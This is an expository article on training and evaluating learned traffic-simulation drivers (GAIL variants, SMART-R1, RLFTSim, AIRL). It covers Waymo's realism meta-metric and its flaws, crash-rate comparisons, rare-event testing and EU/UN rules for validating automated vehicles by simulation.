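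In SMART-R1, Pei and colleagues take a more direct approach and use the meta-metric itself as the reward. After cloning and a round of CAT-K, the model simulates complete scenes, and the official formula scores them. Training makes the chosen tokens more probable if the score is above 0.77 and less probable if it is below. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version during this stage, and a second round of CAT-K then restores some of its fidelity to the recordings.

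The fixed threshold is crude because even a poor drive may exceed 0.77 in an easy scene and be reinforced. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms did worse, however, and all lowered the score of the model they started from. PPO, the algorithm DecompGAIL uses with its learned reward, lowered it most, from 0.7734 to 0.7611. With the fixed threshold, the score rose to 0.7740, and the second round of CAT-K raised it to 0.7746. Pei and colleagues made these comparisons on 2% of the validation scenes, so gains this small are not reliable.

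RLFTSim avoids the threshold by comparing runs of the same scene. The meta-metric gives one number for a whole group of runs, which doesn't show which runs were good. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore recalculate it with each run left out in turn, and reward run *i* with

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{score}_{-j}-\text{score}_{-i},$$

where score₋ᵢ is the score without run *i*. Suppose there are four runs, and the group scores 0.77 without the first and 0.78 without any one of the others. The average is 0.7775, so the first run receives a reward of +0.0075 and the others −0.0025 each. The first run was the most useful, because the score fell furthest without it.

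On the full validation set, this reward raised the meta-metric from 0.7804 to 0.7830, a gain of several times the standard error. Rewarding the model for staying close to the recorded paths left the score almost unchanged at 0.7801, and a hand-written penalty for collisions and leaving the road lowered it to 0.7786. As in the Bosch study, adding explicit safety terms did not make an already good driver model more realistic, at least by this measure.

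### A leaderboard of near-ties

The table gives scores on Waymo's separate test scenes, using the 2025 version of the metric. Displacement error is the average distance from the recorded paths in the closest of the 32 runs, and it does not count toward the score.

| Model | Training | Meta-metric | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | Imitation, with forecasts learned from lidar | 0.7865 | 1.31 m |
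| DecompGAIL | Cloning, then adversarial training | 0.7864 | 1.42 m |
| SMART-R1 | Cloning, then CAT-K and reinforcement learning on the score | 0.7858 | 1.29 m |
| RLFTSim | Cloning, then reinforcement learning on the score | 0.7857 | 1.33 m |
| CAT-K | Cloning, then supervised closed-loop training | 0.7846 | 1.31 m |
| SMART | Cloning | 0.7814 | 1.39 m |

When Guo and colleagues published their results, DecompGAIL led SMART-R1 by 0.0006, about 0.1% of the gap between the constant-velocity model and the recorded traffic. That lead is only about twice the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues report for a single model, and their error does not include variation between training runs. The whole table, from plain cloning to the top entry, spans about 1% of the same gap.

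DecompGAIL also has the largest displacement error in the table, larger even than plain SMART's. Guo and colleagues explain that their method matches the distribution of human behavior instead of following each recorded path. In Waymo's earlier experiment, MGAIL also had larger position errors than cloning. A model can have a large error because it makes different but plausible choices or because it misses some of the choices people make, and the displacement error doesn't show which.

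*AutoWorld* (2026) has since reported a score 0.0001 higher without using a discriminator or any reward. Its model first learns from laser scans to forecast which parts of the scene will be occupied, then uses those forecasts to generate all road users' movements. The RLFTSim paper reports 0.7867 for its own model, but it assumes perfect behavior at traffic lights for every model it compares, so this figure isn't comparable to the scores above. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open, according to its *Challenges* page.

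These results show that adversarial training can compete with its rivals in dense traffic, which PS-GAIL could not do, but they don't show that it is better. DecompGAIL's score may also be slightly better evidence of realism than those of SMART-R1 and RLFTSim, because its discriminator learned from the recordings without using Waymo's formula. That evidence is not fully independent, though, because the researchers used the meta-metric to compare settings for the distance weights.

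### Does a higher score still mean more realistic traffic?

The gap between SUMO's 0.653 and the learned models' 0.78 is large enough to indicate that the learned models match the recordings more closely. A gain in the third decimal place is much weaker evidence of more humanlike traffic, especially when the model was trained on the score itself.

The recordings contain errors that the score counts as human behavior. Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and off-road driving in 16.3%. The collisions are almost certainly labeling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver that copied every recorded movement but had all its collisions and off-road events erased. It scored only 0.72, which would have ranked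 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Exact copies of the recordings, errors included, scored far higher.

Training a model on the meta-metric therefore rewards it for reproducing these errors. This may also help explain why Ahmadi and colleagues' penalty for collisions and leaving the road lowered the score. If a recorded car appears to be off the road, a simulated car that stays on the road doesn't match the recording. Most of SMART-R1's gain over its CAT-K version comes from the off-road and collision measures. We can't tell from the score alone how much of that gain is better driving and how much is closer agreement with faulty labels.

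The score also doesn't measure how often a car collides within one run. Cornelisse added artificial collisions to recorded traffic that scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs reduced the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single run barely changed it from 0.82. The order of events doesn't affect the score either, because each histogram combines all the time steps. The score could still detect the 2017 policy's wobble, since it includes changes in turn rate, but it would not detect a car braking at the wrong moment if the overall distributions stayed the same.

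Other tests can rank drivers differently. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a CAT-K version of SMART with policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the highest meta-metric, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-play policies, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its drives. A developer might prefer SMART for simulating typical human movements, but not for traffic that must reliably reach its destination.

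Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-metric is only a proxy for realism, and that the near-ties at the top may partly reflect its weaknesses. Cornelisse recommends measuring safety separately from human-likeness, and adding tests of how drivers yield, negotiate and choose gaps. Waymo's score covers only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a separate safety test that counts collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations among all moving road users.

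## Can these simulated drivers show whether an automated car is safe?

Adversarially trained drivers can help developers find situations that an automated car handles badly, but they can't yet show how often the car would crash on a real road. Even the best simulated highway drivers in the Bosch study crash thousands of times as often as people do. A tester can correct the overall crash rate with records of real crashes, as Yan, Zou and colleagues did in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) for a roundabout in Michigan. But those records describe crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

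### What a safety test needs from simulated traffic

To test whether an automated car is safe, the simulated drivers must react plausibly to maneuvers that no recording contains, and dangerous events must happen about as often as in reality. A high score on the realism meta-metric does not show either, because the metric compares the simulation with what happened in the recording and does not count how often a car collides within a run.

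Unfamiliar maneuvers are a problem because the NGSIM freeway recordings show people driving among people. O'Kelly and colleagues note that such data don't show how automated cars interact with human drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines one such maneuver. A "minimal risk manoeuvre" reduces risk by bringing the car to a safe stop. The NGSIM recordings contain many cars that stop in traffic jams, but probably very few that stop alone in a free-flowing lane.

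Closed-loop training doesn't fully solve this problem, because the policy is trained only among replayed cars or copies of itself. If those cars never stop without a visible reason, the policy still has to extrapolate how to react when an automated car does.

### From crashes per run to crashes per mile

With the single-bell-curve method, the best Bosch driver without a collision penalty had a collision rate of 0.39% per car in each ten-second run, and the penalty lowered it to 0.17%. Such small percentages can still mean frequent collisions because each run is so short. The table converts them to time and distance, assuming every car drove for the full ten seconds at 25 m/s (90 km/h).

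| Collision rate per run | Driving time per collision for one car | Distance per collision for one car | Total distance per crash, if each crash involves two cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39% | 43 minutes | 64 km | 128 km |
| 0.17% | 98 minutes | 147 km | 294 km |

The last column counts a crash between two cars once instead of twice, which makes it easier to compare with crash statistics. Yan and colleagues cite a human average of about one crash per million miles, or 1.6 million km. On these figures, the simulated drivers without the penalty crash about 12,500 times as often as human drivers, and those with it crash about 5,500 times as often.

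The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different things. Simulators usually treat any overlap between two cars' outlines as a crash, while statistics on human driving tend to leave out minor bumps that nobody reports. But even if the human figure omitted nine crashes in ten, the simulated drivers would still crash more than 500 times as often. The assumed speed matters less, since the ratios would fall by about 30% at 130 km/h.

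The human figure is also an average over all driving, whereas the Bosch scenes came from highway entries and exits, where cars have to merge. The conversion assumes that the risk stays constant during a drive. In the Waymo experiment, doubling the length of the runs multiplied MGAIL's collision rate by 2.65, so a ten-second test may understate the risk on a longer drive.

### Why recordings can't teach drivers how to crash

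A 45-minute recording is far too short to contain a representative sample of crashes. Suppose each of the five main lanes on the US 101 section carried 2,000 cars an hour, which is roughly the most a freeway lane can carry. In 45 minutes, 7,500 cars would each travel 640 m, for a total of 4,800 km (about 3,000 miles). At one crash per million miles, we would expect 0.003 crashes. We would need about 250 hours of such recordings to capture one crash, and nearly three years of continuous filming to capture 100.

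Even if the data included a crash, they would leave out part of its cause, because they record positions and speeds but not whether a driver was tired or looking at a phone.

Because there are no crashes in the human data, the discriminator can learn that colliding cars are simulated. This stops helping long before the policy is as safe as a person. PS-GAIL's fine-tuning phase had 200 rounds of 40,000 steps each. At 25 m/s, that is 100 km of driving per round and 20,000 km in total. A policy that crashed 80 times as often as a person would crash only about once in that distance, so training could hardly distinguish it from a policy with the human crash rate.

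Near misses are more common than crashes, and a policy could learn from them. But the number of crashes depends on how often near misses turn into crashes, and small errors in a learned policy can change that rate a great deal. Yan and colleagues call the scarcity of such events the "curse of rarity". They argue that it worsens the other difficulties of traffic simulation, because many drivers interact and their errors accumulate over time.

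### Too many crashes or too few

If simulated drivers crash too often, their mistakes hide those of the tested car. Suppose one version of an automated car causes a crash every 500,000 miles and an improved version causes one every million miles. In a million miles of simulation, the original would cause two crashes and the improved version would cause one. If surrounding cars also hit each version once every 40 miles, they would add about 25,000 crashes. That number would typically vary by about 160 from one test to the next, so the test couldn't detect a difference of one crash.

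A tester could count only the crashes the automated car caused, but this requires a rule for assigning blame. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that no such rule can cover every case, and that any rule relies on subjective ideas of fault. A developer might also respond to reckless simulated traffic by making the car extremely cautious, which could cause new problems among real drivers.

Simulated traffic with too few crashes makes an automated car look safer than it is. Suppose the car often merges into gaps so short that the driver behind has to brake immediately. If every simulated driver brakes in time, the test will have no crashes. But if one real driver in 10,000 is looking away then, a fleet that makes 10,000 such merges a day will have about one crash a day. A hand-written driver model that always reacts, or a safety layer that removes every collision, would hide this fault.

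The error can also be hard to notice in normal driving. Yan and colleagues give the example of a car entering a roundabout while another is already circulating. If the simulation gets the distribution of distances between the two slightly wrong, it can underestimate how often they crash and overestimate an automated car's safety. Matching the total number of crashes isn't enough either, since too many rear-end collisions could offset too few sideswipes. A car that is bad at avoiding sideswipes would then appear safer than it is.

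### Searching for rare events with GAIL drivers

O'Kelly and colleagues built a test that estimates the probability of a dangerous event instead of trying to prove that a car always drives correctly. They point out that correct driving is hard to define. For example, a car might have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Their test estimates

$$p_\gamma=P_0\big(f(X)\le\gamma\big),$$

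where *X* describes everything that varies between simulations, *f*(*X*) is the shortest time to collision during a run, and γ is a threshold for danger. The base distribution *P*₀ specifies how common each kind of traffic is. It covers the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as the behavior of the surrounding drivers.

Each simulation samples its drivers from a multidimensional bell curve fitted to the 404 parameters in the last layer of the network, using the MGAIL ensemble described earlier. In the main experiment, five cars with these drivers surrounded the tested car on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80.

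The simplest way to estimate the probability is to run many simulations and count the dangerous ones. Estimating a probability *p* with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(*p*ε²) runs. If the event happens once in 100,000 runs, a relative error of 10% requires about ten million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous traffic more common and then correcting for the change. If *P*θ is the altered distribution, and *p*₀ and *p*θ are the corresponding densities, the estimate from *N* runs is

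$$\hat p_\gamma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{f(X_i)\le\gamma\}.$$

Suppose a certain kind of tailgater appears in one run in 1,000 under the base distribution and one in 20 under the altered one. The program records 50 times as many crashes with this driver but counts each as one-fiftieth of a crash.

To find a useful altered distribution, O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method:

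1. The program draws a batch of traffic situations from the current distribution and simulates them.
2. It picks out the most dangerous runs, for example the 1% with the shortest times to collision.
3. It shifts the distribution toward the traffic in those runs, taking account of how likely each was under the base distribution.
4. It repeats the process with the new distribution.

The researchers limited how far the drivers' parameters could change, partly to keep their behavior reasonably human. The search learned to box in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It also made the GAIL drivers take more risks, such as changing lanes and braking hard more often.

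O'Kelly and colleagues report that importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. The gain in precision depended on how rare the event was. For the rarest event in their first experiment, 100,000 ordinary runs gave an estimate of 20 ± 14 per million, while as many runs with importance sampling gave 20 ± 9. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match that precision. For the most common event, which occurred about once in 540 runs, importance sampling was no more precise.

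These comparisons don't count the runs used for the search, which numbered 500,000 in the first experiment. In a second experiment, with a car that steered by camera, the researchers cut the search to 20,000 runs and still found up to 18 times as many dangerous events.

The speed-up makes the estimate more precise without making the driver model more accurate. If GAIL drivers hit the tested car 1,000 times too often, importance sampling still produces that inflated crash rate, only faster. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if the base distribution describes real traffic. They checked their estimates against a larger sample of 1.3 million runs from the same simulator, which tests the sampling method but not the drivers.

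An ensemble doesn't remove this problem. The fitted distribution reflects differences between trained networks, which need not match the differences between people. Aggressive drivers, for example, could be much rarer in the ensemble than on the road. The search may also concentrate on the learned drivers' faults, since these easily create danger.

Finding faults in an automated car requires less accurate simulated drivers than measuring its crash rate does. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that the method can identify dangerous situations efficiently even if the base distribution of driver behavior is wrong. A developer can inspect each situation, decide whether a person might drive as the simulated drivers did, and fix the car if it responded badly.

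A later paper, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), describes a highway simulation based on driving data from the University of Michigan. Making the surrounding traffic more dangerous sped up testing by several orders of magnitude, with the same accuracy as ordinary simulated traffic. This test, too, can only be as realistic as the traffic model it starts from.

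### Fitting the crash rate to real crashes

Yan and colleagues instead adjusted their simulated traffic until its crash rate matched the real one. Their simulator, NeuralNDE, reproduces a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the vehicles' movements, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 provided the types and severity of the crashes.

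A neural network receives the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts what all of them will do next. The researchers trained it with a cloning loss and an adversarial loss, so it belongs to the same family as the MGAIL drivers. But they did not rely on this training to produce the right number of crashes. Two further components act during the simulation:

- The conflict critic checks whether the predicted movements would make two vehicles overlap at the next step, 0.4 seconds later. If so, it lets the crash happen with a certain probability. Despite its name, it does not score how human the driving looks.
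- The safety mapping network changes the vehicles' movements whenever the conflict critic rejects a crash. It learned from a hand-written rule that pushes vehicles apart as though they repelled each other.

The probability of accepting a crash comes from the crash records. The researchers began with one probability for all crashes, ran the simulation, and rescaled the probability according to

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times\frac{\text{real crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}.$$

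If the simulator accepts 10% of predicted crashes and produces five times as many crashes as it should, the researchers lower the acceptance rate to 2%. They repeated this until the total was right, then adjusted each type of crash separately. For instance, if rear-end collisions made up 30% of simulated crashes but only 15% of real ones, the simulator would accept them half as often.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The researchers set the acceptance probability to produce this match, so it shows that the calibration worked but isn't independent evidence of realism. The same applies to the match in crash types.

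The near misses are a better test because they were not calibrated. The distribution of distances between vehicles less than 10 m apart closely matched the recordings, as did the distribution of times between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. The simulated crashes were also similar in severity to those in the police reports, though this may be partly because the simulation had the right mixture of crash types.

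Yan and colleagues found that the safety mapping network, which applies the hand-written safety rule, reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. Adversarial training helped the vehicles interact realistically, but without the safety rule they still crashed far too often.

NeuralNDE may be less reliable once an automated car joins the traffic. If the car hesitates at the entrance and a simulated driver is about to hit it, whether they crash depends on a probability fitted to crashes between human drivers, which may have happened in quite different situations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently around automated cars and that the model might need further development to account for this.

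The short warning time is another weakness. Braking at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds moves a car only 0.64 m from where it would otherwise have been, so avoiding a predicted crash may require an unrealistically abrupt correction. The close match in near misses suggests such corrections don't badly distort the traffic as a whole, but they could still distort the moments a safety test examines.

The method also needs detailed crash records for each place, which most public driving datasets lack. Yan and colleagues suggest using learned drivers at complicated junctions and hand-written rules on the roads between them. They tried this on a small network with an intersection and a roundabout, but their reference data came from the SUMO simulator, so the test shows that the two approaches can work together but doesn't show that the larger network matches human traffic.

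### What regulators require

EU rules allow manufacturers to use simulation as evidence of safety if they can show that it is credible. The 2022 regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions, so the crash rate of human drivers is a relevant benchmark. For the simulation itself, manufacturers have to do the following, among other things:

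- They compare the simulation with real-world measurements, and justify how large a difference they consider acceptable.
- They document their data and explain how gaps, noise and the sampling rate affect the model.
- They search for combinations of inputs that make the model unstable or unrealistic, and identify the parameters that affect its output most.
- For models with random behavior, they measure how much the results vary and make sure that they can repeat any run exactly.
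- They estimate the total uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary.

The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses it and may carry out physical tests.

A manufacturer that used GAIL drivers would have to address many of the problems described earlier. Errors in the NGSIM recordings would count as a limitation of the data. Differences between training runs, which were large for one of the MGAIL methods in the Bosch study, would add uncertainty. The regulation also suggests comparing different modeling approaches. If a car crashed ten times as often among GAIL drivers as among IDM drivers, the manufacturer would have to explain the difference or allow for it in the safety margin.

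The rules do not specify how realistic simulated drivers have to be or how often they should crash. A manufacturer may validate parts of the simulation separately, including road-user interaction, or test the integrated system. The regulation's definitions cover tests in recorded traffic and in traffic that responds to the car, and the regulation does not rule out replaying recordings.

Manufacturers also have to pass specific driving tests. In one, the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. RAIL penalizes its drivers for braking half that hard, so its simulated traffic would probably produce too few of these emergencies. A designer can add them by hand, but then their frequency no longer comes from the learned model.

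After approval, manufacturers must report every year on how their cars perform on the road and show that this performance is consistent with the earlier safety assessment. These reports could reveal that a simulation was too optimistic, but only after the cars are in use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking in March 2026 and left the rules on simulation unchanged.

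Similar rules are on the way in other countries. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which include a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice dated July 30 (2026), participating countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do.

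According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs also covers the credibility of simulations but adds no new obligations. Manufacturers can therefore choose their traffic model, as long as they can justify it.

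Hand-written drivers are easier to defend in one respect, because a tester can vary each of the IDM's few parameters separately and see its effect. O'Kelly and colleagues' driver has 404 parameters in its last layer alone, and none has an obvious meaning. Rahmani and colleagues report that widely used simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA still typically control surrounding traffic with simple rules or recorded paths. Waymo and Bosch researchers have trained adversarial drivers, but the studies described here compare training methods and do not use the drivers to certify a particular car.

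## Can imitation stand in for human values?

A perfect copy of human driving would be as good as the original by any standard, so a designer could in principle train an automated car without writing down what people value on the road. But real copies are imperfect. GAIL measures errors by how often they occur, while people also care how much harm the errors cause. Groups that train cars rather than simulated traffic have therefore added stated goals to imitation or relied on it much less.

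### Describing drivers and deciding how a car should drive

Simulated drivers trained by imitation are meant to drive as people do, so they should reproduce human faults. If one driver in ten follows half a second behind the car ahead, one simulated driver in ten should do so too. Otherwise the automated car under test will meet easier traffic than it would on the road. But developers can also use imitation to train the automated car's own planner, as Waymo did with MGAIL. In that case, the designers would want to remove faults such as the half-second gap.

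RAIL's penalty for hard braking reflects its designers' preferences. The penalty may be reasonable in a real car, but it makes simulated traffic less realistic wherever human drivers do brake hard.

Human performance is also a low target for a machine, because a fleet that drove exactly as people do would kill as many people per mile. Some human habits also make up for human limits. For example, people leave a gap partly because they react slowly, while a computer might react faster but need more room around objects it recognizes poorly.

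### What a perfect match would guarantee

The best argument for imitation is the one that makes the occupancy measure a natural target. If *c*(*s*, *a*) is the unknown cost that people attach to taking action *a* in situation *s*, a policy's expected total cost is

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The policy affects the total only through ρ, so an exact match with people gives the same total whatever *c* is.

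According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, apprenticeship learning could guarantee that a model performs as well as the drivers it imitates only if the true cost function belonged to a class the designers had chosen. If the model matches human behavior exactly, designers don't need to guess what kinds of things people care about.

Even an exact match covers only what the state describes. The sensor beams of the 2017 driver detect vehicles, so a person on the shoulder does not appear in its 51 inputs. Human drivers move over for that person, but a policy could move over just as often at the wrong moments and still match their occupancy measure over those inputs. The guarantee also excludes cost functions that depend on the order of events, such as one for the annoyance of following a car that changes lanes and immediately changes back, unless the state includes recent history. The match also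 holds only for the conditions in which people were driving, so a policy that copies them perfectly on a dry freeway in California may fail on ice.

### How a small mismatch becomes a large cost

Training can only bring the two occupancy measures close together. The total variation distance

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)\big|$$

is the share of its time that the learner would have to spend differently to match people. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved how much a given distance can cost. For costs between 0 and *c*<sub>max</sub>, their result becomes

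$$\big|J_c(\pi)-J_c(\text{human})\big|\le\frac{c_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving. The important factor is *c*<sub>max</sub>, because a learner that matches people almost all the time can still do much worse than they do if its few differences are the most harmful ones.

Suppose a cost function assigns 1 to an ordinary step of driving and 10,000 to a step in a crash. The human drivers never crash. The learner spends 0.1% of its time in crash states and otherwise drives just as they do, so TV is 0.001. The humans' average cost per step is 1, and the learner's is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11, which is almost exactly the worst case that the bound allows.

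With only one sample, a classifier could barely distinguish the simulated drivers from the human ones. If a pair is equally likely to be human or simulated, the best classifier labels crashes "simulated" and everything else "human". It correctly labels every human pair but only 0.1% of the simulated ones, so its accuracy is 50.05%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A discriminator trains on many pairs, so it would probably see enough crashes to recognize them. Late in training, PS-GAIL used batches of 40,000 simulated steps, of which about 40 would come from crashes. But if crashes took up one step in a million and had a cost of ten million per step, the average cost would rise just as much, and at most about one batch in 25 would contain a crash.

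GAIL's objective gives an even weaker guarantee, because it measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS). *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the corresponding limit as *c*<sub>max</sub>√(2 JS)/(1 − γ), stated for rewards instead of costs. To guarantee that the average cost in the first example at most doubles, the divergence would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The objective would then be within about 10⁻⁸ of its minimum, a difference far too small to measure from a few batches of driving. A policy could be that safe without meeting this condition, but the discriminator's objective would not prove it.

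Choosing a discriminator is also difficult because, as Xu and colleagues found, a simpler one generalizes better from limited data, but a richer one is needed to keep the gap in cost small. A simple network may fail to detect the difference that matters most to people. Xu and colleagues also caution that their analysis doesn't show GAIL to be better than cloning overall.

### Why the trained discriminator is not a set of values

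The discriminator's score, which supplies the reward during training, compares people with the current policy, so it can't serve afterward as a record of what drivers want. Suppose people tailgate 10% of the time and the policy only 5%. The ideal score for tailgating is 10/(10 + 5) ≈ 0.67, while the score for keeping a proper distance is 90/(90 + 95) ≈ 0.49. Tailgating gets the higher reward even though people keep their distance nine times as often. If the policy instead tailgates 20% of the time, the score for tailgating falls to 0.33, although people's habits and preferences haven't changed.

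Once the policy matches people exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair in the data, so a considerate merge and a reckless one get the same reward if people make both. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function. In situations that neither people nor the policy visit, the ideal score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The Wasserstein critic has the same problem, because every critic gives two identical distributions the same average score.

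GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reusable statement of its goals. When conditions change, the developer has only the behavior learned under the old conditions to work with.

### Trying to recover a reusable reward

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, gives the discriminator a special form so that something useful remains after training:

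$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here *s*′ is the next state. The program can compute π(*a* | *s*), the probability that its own policy gives to the action, so the discriminator has to learn only *f*. When the policy matches people, *D* is still 0.5 everywhere, but *e*<sup>*f*</sup> now equals the probability that people take the action, so *f* still distinguishes common actions from rare ones.

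The second formula separates what drivers want from how they get it on a particular road. The function *g* is the reward to keep, and *h* estimates how promising each situation is. The separation matters because many different rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose drivers approach a red light at 15 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², so they start braking 28 m before the line. One reward that fits this behavior favors braking at 28 m, and another favors being at rest behind the line. On a slippery road where a car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 56 m to stop. A car trained there with the first reward would still brake at 28 m and run the light, but with the second it could learn to brake earlier.

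Fu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. They used AIRL to learn a reward from a four-legged robot that ran normally, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The robot learned to crawl forward and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had learned from the undamaged robot scored −59 and didn't move forward. On tasks without such changes, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. But restricting the reward to states can hurt imitation. On one running robot, it cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

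Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Objective-aware Traffic Simulation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined AIRL with parameter sharing to simulate city traffic. On the Los Angeles street where their earlier GAIL policy had a position error of 749 m, the new method reduced it to 682 m. To find out whether it had recovered the drivers' goal, they wrote a reward themselves:

$$r=-\left[\left(\frac{v-v_{\text{des}}}{v_{\max}}\right)^2+\lambda\left(\frac{g-g_{\text{des}}}{g_{\min}}\right)^2\right].$$

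In this formula, *g* is the gap to the car ahead or the traffic light. The reward is highest when speed and gap equal their desired values, which depend on the traffic ahead. The researchers trained an expert on this reward, gave each method only the expert's driving, and compared the learned rewards with the original. AIRL's reward was higher for high speeds and safe gaps, whereas GAIL's surrogate reward did not reflect the safe gap.

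Next they raised the cars' maximum acceleration from 2 to 5 m/s² and their maximum braking from 4 to 5 m/s², then trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table gives the average true reward in the new conditions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Driver | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 | 16-intersection network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AIRL policy, unchanged | −0.448 | −0.254 | −0.321 | −0.598 |
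| New policy trained on GAIL's reward | −0.483 | −0.243 | −0.337 | −0.175 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −0.384 | −0.192 | −0.248 | −0.161 |

Retraining on AIRL's reward worked best in every case, but GAIL's reward did almost as well on the largest network. A reward that is useless in theory can therefore still transfer in practice, perhaps because real training stops before the scores become flat. AIRL's recovery was also incomplete, since its policies scored between −0.16 and −0.20 even before the conditions changed, while the experts scored about −0.06.

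The test worked because Zheng and colleagues had written the true reward themselves. No such check exists for human drivers, whose true reward is unknown. AIRL also assumes that demonstrators act optimally for their own reward, apart from some randomness. If people tailgate because they misjudge distances, AIRL will recover a reward that favors short gaps, and that mistake could carry over to new roads.

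AIRL is now used in traffic simulation research. A 2023 review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment on real driving data in which AIRL was much more robust than GAIL and cloning. But designers still add their own preferences. For example, Konstantinidis and colleagues shift all rewards in each round so that the average reaches a target they choose, in order to keep the policy from ending its runs early.

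### Adding a few stated goals

Some goals are easy to write down, so a designer can state those and leave the rest to imitation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Their policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The second term is ordinary behavioral cloning. The reward *R* contains only two penalties, which begin when the car comes within 1 m of another vehicle or of the road edge and increase as it gets closer. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but the penalties have the most influence where the recordings have few examples.

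The researchers ranked scenes by how likely they were to end in a collision or near miss, and trained all the drivers in the table on the riskiest tenth. A failure is a ten-second scene in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses only the penalties here. Route progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the human driver's distance.

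| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% ± 0.82 | 3.64% ± 0.31 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% ± 0.95 | 2.45% ± 0.35 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% ± 0.47 | 5.60% ± 0.86 | 71% |
| Cloning with SAC | 2.59% ± 0.31 | 2.81% ± 0.26 | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than MGAIL. This fits the theory that imitation is weakest where mistakes are rare and serious. Across all scenes, MGAIL made clearly better progress and failed slightly less often, though the difference in failures is within the variation between training runs. The penalties alone produced a poor driver that swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene, it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

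Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of 80 failures, 40 from MGAIL and 40 from the combined method. MGAIL clipped other objects 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined method. But 7 of the combined method's failures came from straying into the wrong lane or merging badly, and none of MGAIL's did. The reward covered collisions and road edges but not lanes, where the driver got worse.

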